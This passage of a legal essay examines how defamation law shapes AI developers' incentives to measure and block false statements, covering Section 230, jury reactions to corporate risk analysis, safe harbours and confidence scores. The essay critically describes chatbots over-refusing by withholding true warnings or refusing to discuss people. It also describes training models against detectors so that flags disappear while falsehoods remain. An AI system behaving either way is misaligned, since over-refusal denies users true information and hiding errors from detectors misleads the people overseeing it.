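A developer that declines to build a detector will usually meet neither requirement. If the relevant fact is that the system produces some falsehoods, the developer already knows it and isn't avoiding it. If the fact is that one particular statement is false, a developer whose system has a 2% error rate thinks this improbable. Not building a detector is also hard to describe as a deliberate action, unless the evidence shows why the developer chose not to. Even an email that read "let's not build it, because then we'd know" would prove only the avoidance. The plaintiff would still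 have to show that someone thought the particular statement was probably false.

Staff who know that 60% of fraud accusations are false could be wilfully blind if they cancel a nearly finished detector to keep its findings out of the logs, or if they hire an outside auditor and withhold every answer that names a person. The second closely resembles how Pentalpha withheld information from its lawyer. A developer that never measured the error rate for accusations would be safer, because it could say that it never believed they were probably false. The wilful blindness rule therefore discourages developers from stopping an inquiry halfway, but it also gives them a reason not to start one.

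Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented in *Global-Tech*, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges shouldn't pretend it is. He doubted that a lawyer who avoids learning whether a client is lying is always as culpable as one who knowingly presents a lie, and suggested that the reason for staying ignorant might matter. Courts can avoid much of this dispute in defamation cases, where reckless disregard is enough even if it isn't knowledge. But Kennedy's point about reasons is still useful. A developer that rejects a detector because most of the answers it blocks are true is behaving sensibly, even though it stays ignorant as a result.

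Developers also can't be sure how far courts will extend these tests. Henderson and colleagues think that a broader use of wilful blindness, or a more general idea of knowledge, would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant, since every developer now knows that its models state some falsehoods. But such a general idea of knowledge would also apply to careful developers and honest newspapers.

### CompuServe, Prodigy and Section 230

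American law created a similar incentive in the 1990s. CompuServe, an early online service, carried Rumorville, an electronic newsletter that another company wrote and uploaded. A competing publisher sued CompuServe over statements in the newsletter. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York compared the service to a bookshop or library. The court ruled for CompuServe because it had no chance to review the newsletter before it appeared and neither knew nor had reason to know about the statements.

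CompuServe's competitor Prodigy advertised itself as a family service. It published rules for users, ran software that screened messages for offensive words, and appointed board leaders who could delete posts. In 1994 an anonymous user of its financial bulletin board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court held that Prodigy's control over content made it a publisher, with a publisher's responsibility for what its users wrote. Prodigy faced more liability than CompuServe because it had moderated its boards.

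Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, and the congressional report on the bill named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision Congress meant to overrule. The first part of Section 230 protects websites from claims over what users post, and the second protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

Generative AI may bring the problem back. Henderson and colleagues explain that a developer might keep its immunity if its system only quotes other people's pages, even if the quotations are horrific. If the developer trains the system to rewrite or avoid that material, the output may become the developer's own content, and the immunity may disappear. They argue that courts should read the second part of Section 230 broadly, so that a developer doesn't become liable by trying in good faith to remove false statements.

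That principle is sound, but the statute supports it only weakly. Section 230 protects the removal of material, and Henderson and colleagues concede that it may not cover a model that writes new text containing the developer's own messages. Defamation would also have to count as "otherwise objectionable", a phrase some scholars read much more narrowly than Henderson and colleagues do.

Even complete success would solve only half of the problem. If a developer faced no liability, whatever its detector found, ignoring the scores would cost it $2,000 a day instead of $17,100, but having no detector would still cost nothing. Section 230 removed the penalty for moderating without adding one for not moderating. Websites moderated anyway, largely because users and advertisers wanted them to, but the strangers a chatbot defames have much less influence over developers.

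The case also shows the danger of deleting too much. Stratton Oakmont's president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so a service that automatically removed every accusation of fraud would have removed a warning investors could have used.

### How juries treat companies that measure risk

Kenneth Simons argues that careful risk analysis should not incriminate the company that does it. This follows from the case of Agatha and her tunnel. If two builders take the same precautions and only one calculates how many workers will be injured, the calculation hasn't hurt anybody. Such calculations may even lead a builder to take a precaution that others miss.

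Juries may punish a company that weighed a safety risk against the cost of reducing it. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after passengers suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis*, attributes the award partly to the company's own study of fire risks and the cost of changing the design. He also describes the case of Sergio Jimenez, a six-year-old who died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had calculated that a stronger latch would cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle, and decided that the risk was too small to justify it. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeals court later threw out.

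A lawsuit over a false accusation could look much like the Chrysler case. In the earlier example, checking a fraud accusation cost 10 cents. If a developer calculated that the check wasn't worthwhile for another category of statement, a plaintiff's lawyer could tell the jury that the company had ruined the plaintiff's reputation to save 10 cents. The jury would see only that one victim, although the calculation covered a million statements, most of them true.

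Viscusi tested this reaction on almost 500 people eligible for jury service, using a fictional car accident. According to the abstract of *Corporate Risk Analysis*, a sound analysis did not reduce punitive damages. Companies that placed a higher value on human life received larger penalties, although a higher value justifies more safety measures. In one version, described in Viscusi's 2012 article, the mock jurors punished the company even though it had used the federal safety regulator's procedures and the regulator's figure for the value of a life.

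Viscusi attributes much of this to hindsight. He argues that jurors compare a death they know about with a trivial saving. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the results but doubts that explanation. Hindsight bias means overestimating how predictable an outcome was after learning that it happened. Everyone in Viscusi's experiment knew about the accident, and there was no evidence that those who read about a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely than the others did. They may instead have objected to a company trading lives for money. If so, jurors disagree on moral grounds, and better instructions about probability won't change their minds.

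MacCoun has the better reading of that experiment. A separate experiment by Viscusi did find hindsight effects. Mock jurors who learned of a rail accident called a risk reckless, though others had approved the same risk beforehand. For a developer deciding whether to measure its errors, the two explanations have similar consequences. How the analysis is presented seems to matter, since Viscusi found in *Punitive Damages* that awards varied with how the company's economic analysis was described at trial.

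These studies are still limited evidence about AI and defamation, because they surveyed individuals rather than deliberating juries and concerned car accidents. Jurors may find it less offensive to weigh money against reputation than against life. The companies had also studied a danger and decided not to fix it, whereas a developer that measures its errors and then blocks the worst ones could give jurors a much better account of its conduct.

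Developers have an extra safeguard in public-figure cases because *Harte-Hanks* requires appeals judges to decide for themselves whether the evidence of actual malice is clear enough, instead of simply deferring to the jury. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did. MacCoun notes that other studies have found hindsight bias in professional judges, so judges' advantage may be small. A private person's negligence claim has no such safeguard, so a developer has more reason to fear how a jury will read its audits.

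### Strict liability and over-blocking

Strict liability gives developers the clearest incentive to look for errors, because they are liable for every falsehood that gets through, whether or not they knew about it. It also gives them no reason to set a misleading cut-off or to train a model until the detector stops producing flags, because their liability doesn't depend on what their logs show. *Gertz* rules out strict liability for most American defamation claims, but strict liability is still a useful comparison for other rules.

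Its main cost is the loss of true statements. Suppose a statement has a probability q of being false. A developer that pays $1 for each falsehood and gains $0.10 from each true answer will withhold the statement when

q × $1 > (1 − q) × $0.10,

which means whenever q is above about 9%. If 10 cents is the full value of a true answer, this is also the best cut-off for the public. But a true report that a financial adviser has a fraud conviction could be worth $1 to the people who read it, while still earning the developer only 10 cents. The best cut-off for the public would then be 50%. The developer would withhold every such report with between a 9% and a 50% chance of being false, although each would do more good than harm on average.

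Henderson and colleagues predict that broad liability might even lead developers to build systems that say only positive things about people, or nothing at all, such as a chatbot that conceals true information about a sexual predator. Justice Byron White, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, answered a similar worry about newspapers by saying that other businesses have to pay for the damage they cause. His reply is fair to victims, but a chatbot company collects very little of the value of a true warning, while a carmaker collects most of the value of a good car in its price.

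Research on other products suggests that the amount of liability matters. Viscusi reports work with Michael Moore in which low liability costs were associated with more research and development, and very high costs with less, though he acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate. A small developer would also pay as much per falsehood as a large one but be less able to afford a detector. At 10,000 statements a day and a 2% error rate, it would owe $200 a day for 200 falsehoods, and a $2,000 detector would cost more than it saved.

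### Negligence that counts available detectors

A court applying negligence can ask whether a detector that the developer could have bought or built would have been worth using, even if the developer never had one. In the example, a developer without the detector would owe $15,100 a day, so building it becomes the cheapest choice. The developer would not have to pay for the 4,900 falsehoods that System B misses, so it would have less reason to block true statements.

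This approach is also fairer to small firms. A service that makes 10,000 statements a day wouldn't be negligent to go without a $2,000 detector. But if a vendor offered the same checks for 0.2 cents per statement, they would cost $20 a day, plus about $5 in withheld answers, and prevent $151 of harm. The firm would then be negligent not to buy them. A market in detectors would therefore raise the standard for small developers without requiring each to employ a research team.

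The court has to examine how the developer uses its detector. A developer could set the cut-off so high that the detector blocks only 100 statements a day, 99 of them false. It could then truthfully advertise 99% precision while letting through 19,901 of the day's 20,000 falsehoods. A plaintiff would need to know how many falsehoods the detector missed and how much harm a lower cut-off would have prevented.

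A fall in the number of flags can also mislead a court, because training a model against its detector can remove the flags without removing the falsehoods. A court should therefore ask for a sample of outputs checked by hand.

Uncertainty about new safeguards could also distort decisions. Viscusi asked state judges to choose between an old drug with a well-known 1 in 100,000 risk of death and a new one whose best estimate was 1 in 150,000 but whose true risk might be as high as 1 in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on the best estimate, 57% of the judges chose the old one. They explained that people blame companies less for familiar dangers. Developers might keep a familiar filter for the same reason, even when a newer detector would probably work better.

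Lawmakers have moved towards rules of this kind. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs must still prove whatever fault the law requires, so the statute doesn't treat developers as knowing about falsehoods they were unaware of. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in Congress in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers over defective designs. Under such a rule, the absence of a practical detector could be evidence against the developer.

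### Notice only

A developer that can be liable only after a complaint has good reason to answer complaints but no reason to look for errors before anyone complains. Nearly all of the $15,100 of daily harm would continue, because the victims don't know about it. The developer would also have some reason to make complaining difficult, for example by demanding the exact prompt and a screenshot that the victim is unlikely to have.

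A developer that receives a complaint may block true statements to save itself the trouble of checking them. Henderson and colleagues point to the abuse of copyright notices and to Eugene Volokh's research, which found that some people had invented lawsuits and court judgments to persuade internet companies to remove information about them. Requiring evidence and letting staff reject complaints that the public record contradicts would reduce this abuse.

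A developer could manipulate the repair too. It might train the model until the complainant's own question no longer produced the accusation, then close the case while other wordings still produced it. Testing a few dozen different questions would expose this with little effort. Small firms can afford a notice rule, since they will receive few complaints, and The Volokh Conspiracy would require only reasonable steps to block a repeated falsehood. A notice rule is therefore a good minimum, but a poor substitute for a rule that covers errors nobody has reported.

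### A safe harbour for developers that measure and act

Henderson and colleagues would replace the state-of-mind requirement for defamation by AI with a safe harbour, which would protect developers from liability if they followed standard practices for reducing false statements. These practices might include human feedback in training, a process for handling persistent errors that people report, and restrictions on sensitive subjects. Henderson and colleagues also suggest that a search engine shouldn't rely on purely generative tools when it claims to identify things on the internet.

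A safe harbour could be very attractive to the developer in the table. Suppose it protected anyone who ran an adequate detector and withheld the statements that were probably false, while everyone else was liable for negligence. The developer could pay $2,490 a day with this protection or $15,100 a day without it. Its measurements would also help its defence, giving it a reason to keep logs despite the lawyer's advice against doing so.

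Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent. The rule would cover a developer's decision to block an accusation after Smith complains, but not an audit of accusations done the month before. A safe harbour could extend similar protection to audits, provided that the developer acted on them. If it protected audits unconditionally, a company could record that 92% of its flagged accusations were false, publish those accusations anyway, and keep the audit from the jury.

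The conditions are difficult to write. If they require only a detector, developers will install a poor one or set a useless cut-off. If they limit the number of flagged statements a developer may release, the easiest way to comply will be to train the model to avoid flags. A better condition would require an outside auditor to check a random sample of outputs by hand, with extra samples of criminal accusations. The auditor should also count the true statements that the developer blocked, because otherwise a developer could pass by making its model refuse to discuss anybody.

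Outside audits are expensive, and large companies may help to write the standards. Lighter requirements for small services would help, as would shared tests that a vendor's detector could pass once for all its customers. Even a good safe harbour leaves the victims of the remaining 4,900 falsehoods without compensation. Keeping liability for falsehoods that someone has reported would at least protect the victims who find out about them.

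The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would create a safe harbour that rewards disclosure without requiring much action. It would protect developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish documents describing how the systems work and where they fail. Developers could easily include an aggregate error rate in these documents. The rate might help a lawyer decide when to trust the system, but it would do little for a stranger whom the system defames.

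### Mandatory confidence scores

A law could instead require developers to attach a confidence score to every factual claim their models make. Developers could then gain no advantage by declining to measure their models' errors, and users would still see true statements that another rule might lead developers to withhold.

However, a law that required only calibrated scores would achieve little, because System A, which gives every statement the same 98%, would comply without identifying any falsehoods. A developer could turn System B into System A by training away the signal that separates true statements from false ones. The developer would still comply, and its logs would no longer contain low scores that could count against it. The law would also have to require resolution, with a separate test for accusations against people.

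Displaying a score also leaves the accusation on the screen, so it protects a job applicant little better than a disclaimer does. For serious accusations, a rule about withholding claims would protect the victim better than a rule about labelling them. Scoring would also be expensive for small firms, because long answers contain many claims and each would need its own score. A requirement limited to claims about criminal convictions, professional misconduct and similar matters would be much cheaper and would cover many of the most damaging falsehoods.

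### Negligent falsehoods in "Truthful AI"

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes standards for what AI systems say, independent of what their developers intended. It distinguishes truthfulness (avoiding false statements) from honesty (asserting only what the system believes). It favours a truthfulness standard partly because outsiders can more easily check whether a statement is true than establish what a model believes.

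Under their standard, AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that were unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognised this. Under a natural reading, the 15,100 low-confidence falsehoods in System B would be negligent, and most of the 4,900 high-confidence ones would not. Removing the detector wouldn't help the developer, because the standard depends on what was feasible. It therefore resembles a negligence rule that takes available detectors into account, except that the statement is judged before the company.

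The standard still needs a numerical threshold for "unacceptably likely." If the threshold is a 50% chance of falsehood, a developer can release accusations that have a 45% chance of being false. If it is 1%, chatbots may fill their answers with qualifications or avoid naming people. The acceptable risk should depend on the harm, so that a system has more freedom to guess when a film was released than whether someone was convicted of a crime.

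Evans and colleagues suggest that institutions could certify systems before release and judge disputed statements afterwards. They recognise that a government or another powerful group could take control of such an institution and use it to enforce its own version of the truth. In the United States, the First Amendment would also limit a general ban on false statements, since in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Defamation is a safer place to try the standard, because courts already decide whether an accusation is false and the accusation harms an identifiable person. A private certification scheme could cover other subjects, and customers could decide how much weight to give its approval.
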